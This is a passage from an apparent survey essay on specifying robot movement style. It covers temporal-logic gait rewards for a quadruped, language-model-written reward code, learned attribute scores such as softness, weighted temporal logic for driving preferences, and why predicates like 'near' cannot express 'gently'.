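Fr = v² / (g · h)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the leg length. Earlier research put the changes at Froude numbers of 0.15 and 0.74. These correspond to about 0.78 and 1.73 metres per second (m/s) for Barkour's 0.41-metre legs, and Atasever and colleagues set the boundaries at 0.7 and 1.7 m/s.

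| Gait | Commanded speed | Conditions on recent motion |
|---|---|---|
| Walking-trot | Up to 0.7 m/s | Diagonal legs move nearly in time with each other. When two feet are down, they are usually a diagonal pair. At some recent moment, at least three feet were down. |
| Trot | 0.7 to 1.7 m/s | The same two conditions on diagonal legs apply. Exactly two feet are down for a large enough share of the time. |
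| Bound | Above 1.7 m/s | The robot is in the air, on its front feet only and on its hind feet only for a large enough share of the time each. All four feet are down for a share within set limits. Diagonal pairs are rare. Each pair of feet lands at least once. |

Every gait also has conditions for safety and for following commands. They limit each motor's torque to 18 newton metres and the body's tilt to a set range, set a minimum body height, and require the robot's speed and turning rate to stay close to the commanded values.

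The conditions apply to a window of the most recent H time steps. Atasever and colleagues chose H = 30, which is 0.6 seconds, or roughly one cycle of slow walking. The share of time for which something is true is

p = (time steps in the window at which it is true) / (time steps in the window)

With these shares, the core of the trot formula is

G(e_diag ≤ ε ∧ p_diag ≥ η ∧ p_two ≥ p_min)

where e_diag measures how far the diagonal legs are out of time with each other, p_two is the share of time with exactly two feet down, and p_diag is the share of those two-foot moments in which the feet form a diagonal pair. The other symbols are thresholds.

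Atasever and colleagues chose what to measure, but took the thresholds from policies that could already perform each gait. They collected 50 runs from each of three expert policies, one per speed range, trained with a revised version of an existing Barkour reward. They then set the thresholds so that the experts would nearly always meet them. For an upper limit on an error, for example, they used a value as high as the 99th percentile of the experts' errors. They note that they could have used values from the literature instead.

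### Turning the formulas into a reward

Ordinary robustness takes the smallest margin in a group of conditions. Atasever and colleagues use a smooth version, a weighted average in which small margins count for much more. For margins z₁, z₂ and so on,

μ = Σ πₖzₖ, where πₖ = exp(−βzₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βzⱼ)

A larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum. Suppose the robot has exactly two feet down for 24 of the 30 steps in a window, and those feet form a diagonal pair in 18 of the 24. The shares are 0.8 and 0.75. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, the margins are 0.1 and −0.05. If β = 10, the weights are about 0.18 and 0.82, so μ is about −0.023. The result mostly reflects the failed condition, and the robot can raise it by using diagonal pairs more often. A small increase in the two-feet share alone would slightly lower μ, because it would shift even more weight to the failed condition.

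With the smooth version, a value above zero no longer guarantees that the robot met every condition. If β = 10, margins of 0.1 and −0.01 give a μ of about 0.017, although the robot narrowly failed the second condition.

The reward combines three such values, for safety, following commands and gait, and subtracts a penalty for motor effort:

r = w_safe · tanh(μ_safe) + w_track · tanh(μ_track) + w_gait · tanh(μ_gait) − w_effort · J

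J is the sum of the squared motor torques, averaged over the window. The function tanh keeps each of the three values between −1 and 1, so one large margin cannot outweigh the rest. The weights are between 1.0 and 1.3. Because the window moves forward with the robot, the agent receives this reward at every step, whereas Li and colleagues gave their robustness reward only at the end of a run.

A designer can also use the formulas to diagnose a bad run. If a robot bounds badly, the designer could tell from the separate margins, but not from a single total, whether it spends too little time in the air or tilts its body too far.

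### The right speed with the wrong gait

Atasever and colleagues compared their formulas with four alternatives. The first was Barkour's standard hand-written reward. The second was reward code that GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote directly, following the method in *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The third was a set of temporal logic formulas that GPT-5.5 wrote. The fourth switched between the three expert policies without new training.

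They tested each at nine speeds, with 20 runs per speed. A run succeeded if the robot's average speed after the first second was within 15% of the commanded speed.

| Commanded speed | Hand-written formulas | GPT-5.5 formulas | Text2Reward | Standard reward | Expert policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1.6 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 m/s | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.0 m/s | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
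| 2.1 m/s | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages don't measure gait. Text2Reward reached 100% at 1.3 and 1.6 m/s with the wrong gait, and the standard reward reached 100% at 1.9 m/s without changing to a bound. Only the hand-written formulas consistently produced the right gait across the whole range.

The policy trained on the formulas also worked at speeds beyond the examples. The bounding expert supplied runs only between 1.5 and 1.8 m/s, and the experts failed from 1.9 m/s upwards, but the policy still bounded successfully at 2.0 m/s. Thresholds from examples can therefore describe a gait without limiting the robot to the speeds in those examples.

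The gait wasn't always efficient. Atasever and colleagues measured the cost of transport, the energy used divided by the robot's weight times the distance travelled. At 0.3 m/s it was 2.1 for the policy based on hand-written formulas and 0.9 for the expert policy, which also walked correctly. The researchers warn that short distances inflate this measure at low speeds, but that affects both policies.

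The evidence about gait is weaker than the evidence about speed, because the researchers themselves judged the gaits from videos. A stronger test would use judges who didn't know which reward had produced each video, or contact measurements that weren't part of the training reward.

### How long the window has to be

The researchers also varied the window length, H. With H = 1, the hand-written formulas still gave 100% success on speed, compared with 95.6% for H = 30. But windows of 1 and 5 steps didn't consistently produce the right gait, while windows of 10 or more did.

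A formula can be impossible to satisfy if its window is too short. The bound formula, for example, requires some time in the air, some on the front feet alone and some on the hind feet alone. A robot can be in only one of these positions at each step, so the window must be at least three steps long.

But longer windows weren't always better. When the commanded speed rose during a run, the robot changed from a trot to a bound in 50% to 90% of runs with a 10-step window, but in at most 35% with longer ones. For the change from a bound to a trot, a 20-step window worked best, with success rates of 85% to 100%, compared with at most 10% for the 10-step window. Changes between walking and trotting succeeded almost every time with any of the three windows. Atasever and colleagues suggest that future versions could adjust the window to suit each gait change.

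The researchers tested the policy only in simulation, though they varied friction and motor strength during training, which can help a policy transfer to a real robot. On terrain unlike the training ground, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 runs down a 5° slope, 9 of 20 up the slope, and 4 of 20 up shallow stairs. The experiments by DeFazio and colleagues remain the better evidence that a robot trained on written gait rules can follow them in the real world.

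### Formulas written by language models

Writing temporal logic takes expertise most robot users lack. In a follow-up, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, September 2026), GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 wrote the formulas instead. Each model received a task description and a grammar of permitted formulas. The models used symbols in place of numbers, as in "body tilt ≤ φ_max", and the researchers again set the numbers from 50 expert runs per speed range.

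Language models can propose formulas that look sensible but don't suit the task, so the researchers filtered out any formula whose median robustness throughout the expert runs was below 0. Suppose a model proposes that at least three feet should always be on the ground. An expert that trots usually has two feet down, so the median robustness is 2 − 3 = −1, and the filter removes the formula.

The filter can remove conditions that are too strict, but it keeps conditions that are too weak to affect the gait, and it can't add conditions the model left out.

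Results depended on the model. The table lists the speeds at which each policy followed the command in every run, and the speeds at which it also used the prescribed gait.

| Source of the reward | Correct speed | Correct speed and gait |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formulas | 0.3 to 2.1 m/s | 0.3 to 2.1 m/s |
| GPT-5.5 formulas | 0.3 to 1.6 m/s | 0.3 to 1.3 m/s, partly at 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 formulas | 0.3 to 2.1 m/s | 1.6 to 2.1 m/s |
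| Text2Reward | 0.3 to 1.6 m/s | 0.3 to 0.7 m/s |

Every run of the Text2Reward policy at 1.9 m/s or faster ended early, because of a fall or for another reason. The hand-written formulas scored 100% at 2.1 m/s this time, compared with 70% in July, so small differences at the highest speeds may not mean much.

The difference between GPT-5.5 and Qwen may come from their window lengths as well as their formulas. For each model, the researchers chose the window length that performed best in validation. The published averages match a window of 1 step for Qwen and 20 steps for GPT-5.5. In July, a 1-step window had produced the right speed but not reliably the right gait, and Qwen's policy behaved the same way below 1.6 m/s.

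The robot generally followed speed commands better with short windows. Qwen's success rate fell from 100% with a 1-step window to 27.8% with a 30-step one. Atasever and colleagues explain that an "always" condition depends on the worst moment in the window, so one mistake keeps lowering the reward long after the robot has corrected it. This makes it harder for the agent to learn which action caused the problem.

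### What happened when nobody specified a gait

The same paper includes policies whose specifications didn't mention gait. The GPT-5.5 formulas and Text2Reward both achieved 100% success at all nine speeds and were energy-efficient. By the usual measures, they were the best policies without a prescribed gait.

Yet the robots moved with something like a bound at every speed. At a commanded speed of 0.3 m/s, they kept moving their legs rapidly and bounced up and down, which Atasever and colleagues call "visibly unnatural and undesirable". The cost of transport at that speed was 1.16 for GPT-5.5's policy without a gait and 2.10 for the hand-written gait formulas, so a designer who judged by speed and energy alone would have chosen the bouncing robot.

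When the gait conditions were added, GPT-5.5's formulas and Text2Reward both stopped succeeding at high speeds. Qwen's policy improved, but without those conditions it had failed in every run at 1.6 m/s and above.

### Energy and volume as measures of style

Other written descriptions of style use general physical quantities instead of foot contacts. In *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021) start from a reference motion, such as a recorded cartwheel, and let a simulated character deviate from it within broad limits. In their basic version, the character's centre of mass must stay within 0.2 metres of the reference in each direction, its joints within about 40° and its hands and feet within 0.5 metres. The run ends when the character breaks a limit. For style experiments, they loosen the limits further.

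Within these limits, a style reward can push the motion in a chosen direction. For calmer movement, it is

r_style = (E_max − E) / (E_max − E_min), limited to values between 0 and 1

E is the energy of the character's movement relative to its centre of mass, and the range runs from 20 to 100. A movement with E = 40 earns 0.75 and one with E = 80 earns 0.25. To reward livelier movement, the designer reverses the formula.

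A second reward depends on V, the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses selected points on the body. V is smaller for a hunched character than for one with outstretched arms. The reward for a compact style is exp(−V/α), and the reward for an expansive style is 1 − exp(−V/α), with α = 0.12. Another factor discourages violent movements.

These rewards produced visibly different versions of the same skill, but they worked much less well alongside a reward for copying the reference closely. Ma and colleagues gave the style reward a weight between 0.5 and 0.8 and the copying reward the rest. With equal weights, no new style appeared. Higher style weights mostly made the cartwheel or dance unstable or caused it to fail, because each reward penalized what the other encouraged. When the researchers added the loose limits to the same mixture, the character learned stylized skills at every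 weight.

A designer can adjust energy and volume to make a movement calmer, livelier, smaller or larger, but may not know which combination looks happy. To produce a happy run, Ma and colleagues used a recording of a happy walk and a network that compares the styles of two motions. They wrote down only the limits that kept the character running.

### Reward code corrected in plain words

A person who can't write a formula may still be able to point out what looks wrong. In several systems, a language model turns such comments into reward code.

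Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, give GPT-4 a set of ready-made reward terms. One model describes the requested motion by filling in a template, and another chooses the terms' targets and weights. The reward is

R = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the difference between a measured quantity and its target, nᵢ turns that difference into a penalty, and wᵢ is the weight. If a robot's body is 0.3 metres high, the target is 0.5 and the weight is 2, a simple distance penalty gives −0.4. The request "stand taller" would raise the target.

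A planner recalculates the robot's movements immediately, without reinforcement learning, so the user can watch the result and reply. Yu and colleagues used four instructions to get a simulated four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs and moonwalk. In an instruction, the user can say what should change, which they can't do by choosing between two clips.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, give GPT-4 more freedom. It reads the simulator's code and writes a complete reward function, which an agent then uses for training. For a humanoid that was supposed to run, the process went as follows:

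1. The first reward was based on forward speed, with penalties for energy use, extreme joint angles and falling. The humanoid moved forward in squat jumps.
2. A person asked for running. GPT-4 added terms for alternating legs, feet on the ground and an upright torso. The humanoid now walked like a duck, with its torso very low.
3. The person pointed this out, and GPT-4 added terms for height. The humanoid hopped on one foot.
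4. GPT-4 added penalties for using the legs unequally and for turning quickly, but it dropped the penalty for a low torso.
5. The person noticed the omission and asked GPT-4 to restore the penalty.

The researchers then showed 20 people videos of this humanoid and of one trained on Eureka's best reward without human comments. A large majority preferred the corrected humanoid, although it ran a little more slowly. The study covers only one behaviour, but the viewers were new to the project, so their preferences are better evidence about style than the researchers' own judgement.

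Each correction removed one unwanted movement, and the next policy produced another that the reward allowed. The final reward was still a readable list of measured quantities. A person learned which quantities mattered by watching the robot, much as Zhou and Dragan chose measurements by watching an actress.

*Text2Reward* uses a similar process. GPT-4 writes the reward code from an instruction and a short description of the simulator, and the user can comment on videos of the trained robot. When the instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, the user had to add which way up its body should be.

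The same method taught the one-legged Hopper robot to do a backflip. OpenAI's hand-written reward had also produced a backflip, but an inelegant one. Xie and colleagues watched videos of 100 test runs and counted all of them as successful. But they scored only whether the robot did a backflip, so the result doesn't show whether its backflip was as elegant as one learned from comparisons.

A newer language model hasn't made the code reliable. In the September 2026 tests with GPT-5.5, Text2Reward produced the wrong gait at medium speeds even though the task specified a trot.

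### Why gaits are easier to define than other kinds of manner

Gaits had precise definitions before anyone wrote rewards for them. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025) describes how Hildebrand classified four-legged gaits by phase relations between limbs, meaning how far each leg is through its cycle compared with the others. In a trot, diagonal legs are at the same point in the cycle, and the two pairs are half a cycle apart. The paper uses symmetries in leg movements to design rewards for a Unitree Go2 robot.

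Foot contact is also simple to measure. It is either present or absent, so each foot needs only one predicate, and a robot can detect it with force sensors. Words such as "graceful" have no similar definition, and it is less clear which measurements would capture them. Extending the success with gaits to such qualities depends on finding suitable predicates.

Researchers who use written rewards recognize this difficulty. Ma, Liang and colleagues note that some behaviour, such as "running in a stable gait", is hard to specify mathematically, so they let people comment on the results. Yu and colleagues think "walk gracefully" is hard to convey even in ordinary language, and suggest that users could show the robot a video instead.

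## The case for named attributes with learned meanings

In Guan and colleagues' Relative Behavioral Attributes (RBA) approach, a robot's owner asks for softer movement or smaller steps, and a trained model supplies the meanings of those words.

The robot's developers teach the model its attributes once, using example clips, and every later user can adjust the robot with the same vocabulary. Preference learning usually starts over for each user, and users compare behaviors without naming the quality that should change.

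### Learning a score for each attribute

Guan and colleagues propose two methods. The global method begins with clips that someone has ranked by each attribute. A neural network f looks at one state at a time, together with a code for the attribute α, and the score of a whole trajectory τ is the sum over its states:

ζ(τ, α) = Σ f(s, α), summed over all states s in τ

Training fits these scores to the rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, used here to predict which clip shows more of the attribute rather than which clip a person prefers. If a careful walk scores 2 for softness and a stomping walk scores −1, the predicted probability that the careful walk ranks as softer is about 0.95. The person ranking the clips only has to recognize soft walking, whether or not they like it.

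These scores describe finished clips, but an agent learns more easily from a reward at every step. A second network therefore learns a reward r(s, v), where v is a list of target scores, one for each attribute. To train it, a program picks three clips at random, uses the scores of one as the target, and labels whichever of the other two has scores closer to the target as preferred. If the target is 3 for softness and −1 for step size, a clip with scores of 2.5 and −1 beats a clip with 0 and 2. The program can make as many comparisons as training requires without asking a person.

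### A session with two attributes

The global method searches for the scores a user wants by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Each attribute's range initially runs from the lowest to the highest score among the training clips. The robot shows the behaviour for the middle of each range, and the user's reply rules out one half.

Suppose both ranges run from −4 to 4, and the user would be happiest with a softness of 2.8 and a step size of −1.2. The user doesn't know these numbers and only sees the robot walk.

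| Round | Target softness | Target step size | User's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Softer, with smaller steps |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | Softer still, but with larger steps |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | That's fine |

After the first reply, softness must lie between 0 and 4 and step size between −4 and 0, so the second round uses the midpoints, 2 and −2. The third walk is within 0.2 of the ideal on both attributes. The user doesn't have to describe how a robot keeps its balance while taking short, soft steps, because the learned reward covers that.

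### Asking for the smallest noticeable change

The global method needs a fixed list of attributes, since v has one number for each. The local method handles one request at a time and can in principle cover any number of attributes. Its reward has the form r(s | α, h, τ_c), where τ_c is a clip of the robot's current behaviour and h is the requested direction ("more" or "less").

The developers supply pairs of clips in which the second differs from the first by a small but noticeable amount in one attribute. For the red block, the first clip might show a push and the second a slightly gentler push along the same path. Training raises the reward for the second clip above that of random clips, most of which differ from the first too much, too little or in some other respect. Once the robot has made the change, its new behaviour becomes the reference for the next request.

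Small steps make the search slower. The training pairs are also harder to collect than ranked clips, and people may disagree about what counts as the smallest noticeable change.

### Feedback compared with preference learning

Guan and colleagues tested both methods on nine attributes in four simulated settings:

- a two-legged walker (step size and softness)
- an arm lifting an object (speed and instability)
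- a car changing lanes (sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind)
- a snake (width of its bends, compression and speed)

Each setting had 20 target behaviours that were absent from the training clips. A trial succeeded if the final behaviour was within a set tolerance of the target. This tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten parts. The attribute methods could use up to 30 pieces of feedback, and preference learning could use up to 500 comparisons. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average amount of feedback in successful trials.

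| Method | Lane change | Arm | Snake | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 95%, 3.95 | 100%, 2.80 | 85%, 4.17 | 100%, 3.75 |
| Global, attributes described in words | 100%, 3.05 | 100%, 2.50 | 80%, 6.38 | 95%, 3.78 |
| Local | 70%, 7.07 | 70%, 12.23 | 55%, 6.45 | 95%, 5.47 |
| Local, attributes described in words | 90%, 5.78 | 80%, 10.75 | 60%, 4.17 | 90%, 5.16 |
| Preference learning | 100%, 162.3 | 60%, 159.5 | 5%, not reported | 100%, 84.6 |

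Preference learning needed 23 to 57 times as much feedback as the basic global method in the cases where an average is available. On the snake, it reached only one of the 20 targets.

These counts leave out the effort of teaching the attributes. The global method needed about 200 labelled clips to learn two attributes, and the local method about 200 pairs. If each clip counts as one answer, the global method saves effort from the third user onwards on the walker and from the second on the lane change. Labelling could take more effort than this, since fully ranking 200 clips takes more than 1,000 pairwise comparisons for each attribute.

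A stricter test used tolerances five to ten times narrower. The basic global method then succeeded in 55% to 80% of trials and needed about seven or eight pieces of feedback, three or four more than with the wider tolerances. This is roughly the increase expected from bisection, because halving a range three more times makes it eight times narrower. Preference learning succeeded in at most 35% of trials in any setting.

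### What the simulated users could not test

Programs generated all the feedback, using either the behaviour's true attribute values or a stand-in measurement. For the walker's softness, the stand-in was how fast the feet moved and landed. The network therefore learned from rankings to recover a measurement that someone had already defined. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a network can learn a kind of softness that people recognize but can't define.

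The clips were synthetic too. Guan and colleagues produced them by programming the movements directly or by training agents on elaborate hand-written rewards. After each reply, they sampled many runs from the policies that had generated the clips and selected the run with the highest learned reward, instead of training a new policy. Preference learning was tested with the same advantages, so the comparison is fair, but the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do if it trained on the learned reward and could exploit errors in that reward.

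Most of the global method's few failures occurred at the ends of the scale. The network gave nearly equal scores to behaviours at an extreme, such as very soft movements, so the method had trouble going beyond the range in its clips. Scoring one state at a time is another limitation, because a single state may not reveal whether a movement is steady. For the arm, Guan and colleagues had to combine five consecutive states into one so that the network could detect instability.

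Finally, someone has to choose the attributes. Guan and colleagues tried a method that looks for them in unlabelled clips. It grouped clips that looked alike but didn't put them in any meaningful order.

### Attributes that people judge

Later work has tested attributes with real people. In *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot and marked, separately for each attribute, which clip showed more of it. For a two-legged walker, the attributes were speed, torso height, stride length, whether the robot favoured its left or right leg, and "humanness", meaning how human its movement looked. Dong and colleagues think only human intuition can judge humanness.

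Dong and colleagues object that the reward in RBA scores single steps rather than the whole trajectory, and that the agent has to train again whenever the user's wishes change. Their own network takes the whole trajectory as input and gives each attribute a strength between 0 and 1.

They avoid this by training a diffusion model on clips labelled with attribute strengths. The model generates movements by starting with noise and gradually removing it. The user sets targets for some attributes and leaves the rest open. The model generates several movements, the strength network picks the one closest to the targets, and the robot takes the first step of that movement and plans again. The learned meanings therefore guide the planner without a reward function. Planning is slow because every movement takes many rounds of noise removal.

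Dong and colleagues tested whether people could perceive the differences by setting one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and asking them to sort the three videos. Guessing would give the right order about 17% of the time. The 424 evaluators sorted AlignDiff's videos correctly 85% of the time on average, compared with 25% for videos of an agent trained on an attribute-based reward, which the paper treats as an improved version of RBA. For humanness alone, they sorted AlignDiff's videos correctly 93% of the time for the walker and 73% for a humanoid.

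This is better evidence than the simulated softness, because nobody had a formula for humanness. The comparison with RBA is weaker evidence, because all the methods used the same strength network and AlignDiff's competitors never learned useful behaviour on the humanoid. The gap therefore mostly reflects how well each method turns attribute strengths into movement.

Evaluators sorted 85% of AlignDiff's videos correctly when people supplied the labels but only 74% when scripts did, although the scripted labels led to slightly better automatic scores. The scripted labels evidently differ somewhat from what people mean by the words, which is a reason for caution about results from simulated users.

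AlignDiff needed more labels than RBA. On a one-legged robot, cutting the number of labels from 10,000 to 2,000 barely changed how well behaviour matched the targets, but cutting it to 500 made the match about 16% worse.

### How much is "a bit more"?

A robot trained on coarse labels such as "gentle" and "firm" may respond to "a bit more firmly" by pressing as hard as it can. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) labels only the two extremes of a style and lets a language model choose values in between.

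In one of their tasks, a simulated arm wipes a table with a cloth, and moving lower presses harder. A network assigns each of 30 demonstrations a style value z. Training pushes the values towards the rule

|zᵢ − zⱼ| = β · d(ξᵢ, ξⱼ)

where d is the average difference between two demonstrations at matching moments and β is a constant. Equal steps in z should then produce roughly equal changes in behaviour. The language model receives the two ends of the scale with their labels, the previous value and the user's request. If 0 is the gentlest wipe, 1 is the firmest and the last wipe was 0.4, it might answer "a bit more pressure" with 0.5.

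Robledo and colleagues report more precise control, with fewer labels, than they got from a robot that takes the words as direct input. Their distance rule provides the ordering that Guan and colleagues couldn't get from unlabelled clips. The rule probably works because the demonstrations differ mainly in the height of the arm. If they also differed in speed, d would mix speed with pressure.

Some words don't need a learned meaning. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a language model turns requests into multipliers for quantities such as speed and force. The multipliers range from about 1/3 to 3, and 1 means no change. "Gentler" might halve a force of 10 newtons, while "just a bit faster" calls for a multiplier slightly above 1. The designers decided in advance that gentleness concerns force, and the language model sets only the amount.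 This approach suits a quality with one obvious measurement but would not help with humanness.

### Requests in the user's own words

A fixed list of attributes is also awkward for users, who may want something that isn't on it. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets users give feedback in their own words, such as "move farther from the stove".

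They train networks to turn trajectories and sentences into vectors. Each training example has two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. Training makes the sentence's vector ψ point in the same direction as φ_B − φ_A, the difference between the trajectories' vectors. The vector for "move faster" thus gives a direction in which any trajectory can change.

When a user comments on a run with vector φ, the program treats φ + ψ as an imaginary improved run and trains a reward function to score it higher than both the real run and the imaginary runs that other sentences would have produced. The second comparison assumes that a user who mentions the stove, out of everything they could have mentioned, probably cares most about it.

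Ten people tried this with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 comments and, separately, made 20 comparisons. In a survey afterwards, they rated the language method 23.9% higher on average. They also spent 11.3% less time on each answer, even counting the time spent typing, because they watched one run instead of two. Comparisons did better only on convenience, with eight people finding them convenient compared with six for language.

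The study is small, but its evidence from real users and a real robot supports the case for words. It doesn't test the large reduction in user feedback reported for RBA, since both methods received the same number of answers.

A robot that accepts free wording still understands only a limited range of remarks. The training sentences described only differences in speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. Hirota and colleagues note that their model is limited to objects from its training, and leave vaguer remarks such as "Be careful around that stove" to future work.

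*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that uses typed corrections to revise the set of features on which a robot bases its reward. Participants watched a simulated arm and corrected it until it followed an assigned preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX had learned the reward by the end of the corrections, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. A robot that can add features therefore apparently needs a way to remove them too. However, the participants were teaching preferences they had been given, which may be easier than working out their own.

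### Written rules with learned weights

Another group of researchers divides the work the other way round. Experts write the rules in temporal logic, and a program learns from comparisons how much each part matters to a particular person. The notation is weighted signal temporal logic, which multiplies each margin by a positive weight before taking the minimum:

r(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = min(w₁ · r(φ₁), w₂ · r(φ₂))

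*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) applies it to driving styles. Suppose a car has to keep a minimum distance from a pedestrian and stay under a speed limit. Ride A has margins of 4 for distance and 1 for speed, and ride B has 2 for both. With both weights set to 1, A scores min(4, 1) = 1 and B scores min(2, 2) = 2, so B ranks higher. With weights of 0.5 for distance and 2 for speed, A scores min(2, 2) = 2 and B scores min(1, 4) = 1, so A ranks higher, which suits a passenger who mainly wants distance.

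If ride C has a distance margin of 10 but breaks the speed limit by 1, its score is negative for any positive weights, so it always ranks below A and B. The method's main attraction is that a passenger's taste can reorder the legal rides but can never put an illegal ride above a legal one. Moments in time can also have weights, which lets the formula reflect when a margin matters most.

Eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated rides at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. All the rides were legal. For each person, the program tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the set that best fitted the training pairs. It correctly predicted 77.0% of choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing on pairs held back for testing. A standard Bradley-Terry model predicted 75.7% and 88.4%, so using the traffic rules as a framework did not reduce accuracy.

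The difference was much larger when Karagulle and colleagues paired legal rides with illegal ones, using the models for one participant. The weighted formula chose the legal ride every time, as the mathematics guarantees. The Bradley-Terry model, which had seen only legal rides in training, chose the legal ride 40% of the time. Adding 50 legal-illegal pairs to its training data raised this to 87%.

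Random sampling may miss the best weights. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) take logarithms to turn the products of weights and margins into sums that a standard optimization program can handle. Their method also accepts rankings and demonstrations.

One test used a five-part formula for a good Formula 1 race, with weights fitted to three years of results from Monza. With non-finishers included, the formula ordered 85.3% of pairs of cars correctly for the 2025 race. Without the part about lap times, accuracy rose to 90.2% on the earlier races but fell to 64.7% in 2025, so the learned weights couldn't make up for the missing condition. Similarly, if no expert writes a condition about smooth braking, a passenger who cares about it may have no weight to adjust.

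The formula's structure also limits which rankings the weights can produce. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) consider a formula with two conditions and four runs whose margins are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The weights can produce fewer than a third of the 24 possible rankings. For example, they can't rank the lopsided first and last runs above the two more balanced ones, so the formula can't represent the preferences of someone who dislikes compromises.

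Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" solves the problem, provided each copy has its own weights. One copy can then favour the first run and the other the last, which makes all 24 rankings possible. Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights but doesn't help. The original formula and the two joined versions are logically equivalent, so they accept the same runs, but they differ in which human preferences they can fit.

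## Is the limit in the logic or in the choice of predicates?

A richer logic would help the passenger who cares about smooth braking only if one of its predicates concerned braking. The same reasoning applies to gentleness and leads to a short proof.

### Runs with the same labels

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) defines the trace of a run as its sequence of labels. Whether a run satisfies a temporal logic formula depends only on its trace, so two runs with the same trace satisfy the same formulas.

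The same holds for simple reward machines, where the machine's state and the label determine a numerical reward. The machine starts both runs in u₀. If it is in the same state u at some step of both runs, the shared label ℓ gives the same reward δᵣ(u, ℓ) and the same next state δᵤ(u, ℓ). By induction, the rewards match at every step, so the two runs have equal returns for any discount factor. Adding a stack or a counter makes no difference if the labels alone determine its contents.

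Suppose the only predicate is near(red, blue), which is true when the blocks are within 20 cm of each other, and a program checks it once a second. In a gentle run, the robot's hand eases the red block across the table. In a violent run, the hand waits two seconds and then hits the block.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle run: distance between blocks (cm) | 50 | 39 | 28 | 17 | 15 |
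| Gentle run: top hand speed since last check (m/s) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Violent run: distance between blocks (cm) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Violent run: top hand speed since last check (m/s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Label in both runs | {} | {} | {} | {near} | {near} |

No formula or simple reward machine that uses only "near" can reward these runs differently.

A timing rule can partly solve this problem. In the earlier example, the swat finished at step 50 and the careful push at step 200, so the labels differed. A designer could forbid the blocks from being near each other before step 150. But the agent could satisfy that rule by waiting 150 steps and then swatting the block.

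Learned rewards have the same weakness. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies reward models that turn a language model's answer into a list of features and then score the features, so two answers with the same features always get the same score. Peng and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their discriminator received no joint velocities.

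### Adding speed to the vocabulary

Suppose the designer adds a predicate "slow", which is true when the hand's top speed since the last check is below 0.2 m/s. At 3 seconds, the label is now {near, slow} in the gentle run and {near} in the violent one. The formula

F near ∧ G slow

is true of the gentle run and false of the violent run. It uses only "eventually", "always" and "and", so the logic was already rich enough and the vocabulary was the obstacle. Gait formulas work for the same reason, since their predicates describe foot contact.

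Some methods can distinguish the runs without a new predicate. In the general reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues, rewards can depend on the raw transition, so a machine could give a reward of −v² at every check, where v is the top hand speed. The penalties would total about 0.05 for the gentle run and 0.64 for the violent run, although their labels are identical. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) similarly lets a machine use a number, such as the distance to some gold, alongside a true-or-false feature for reaching it.

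Measurements help only if someone chooses the right ones. Robustness is also computed from measurements, but the robustness of "eventually near" is 5 in both runs because the blocks end up 15 cm apart in both.

Subramani and colleagues avoid the problem by giving linear temporal logic (LTL) an atom for every possible transition, so that any difference between two runs affects the labels. This works in theory but would be impractical for a robot. Even a coarse model with 1,000 hand positions and 10 speeds has 10,000 states, so with 5 actions it would need 10,000 × 5 × 10,000 = 500 million atoms.

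### Why "near" has no place for "gently"

The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed an analysis of adverbs in 1967 that helps explain the gap. Kennedy (2007), in *Introducing Events*, sets out the puzzle behind it. If Jones buttered the toast slowly with a knife, it follows that Jones buttered the toast slowly, and also that Jones buttered the toast. Davidson explained this by treating such sentences as descriptions of an event: there was an event e, e was a buttering of the toast by Jones, e was slow, and e was done with a knife. Dropping an adverb removes one of these conditions, and the others remain true. "The robot gently pushed the red block next to the blue one" becomes

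∃e [push(e, robot, red) ∧ ends_near(e, red, blue) ∧ gentle(e)]

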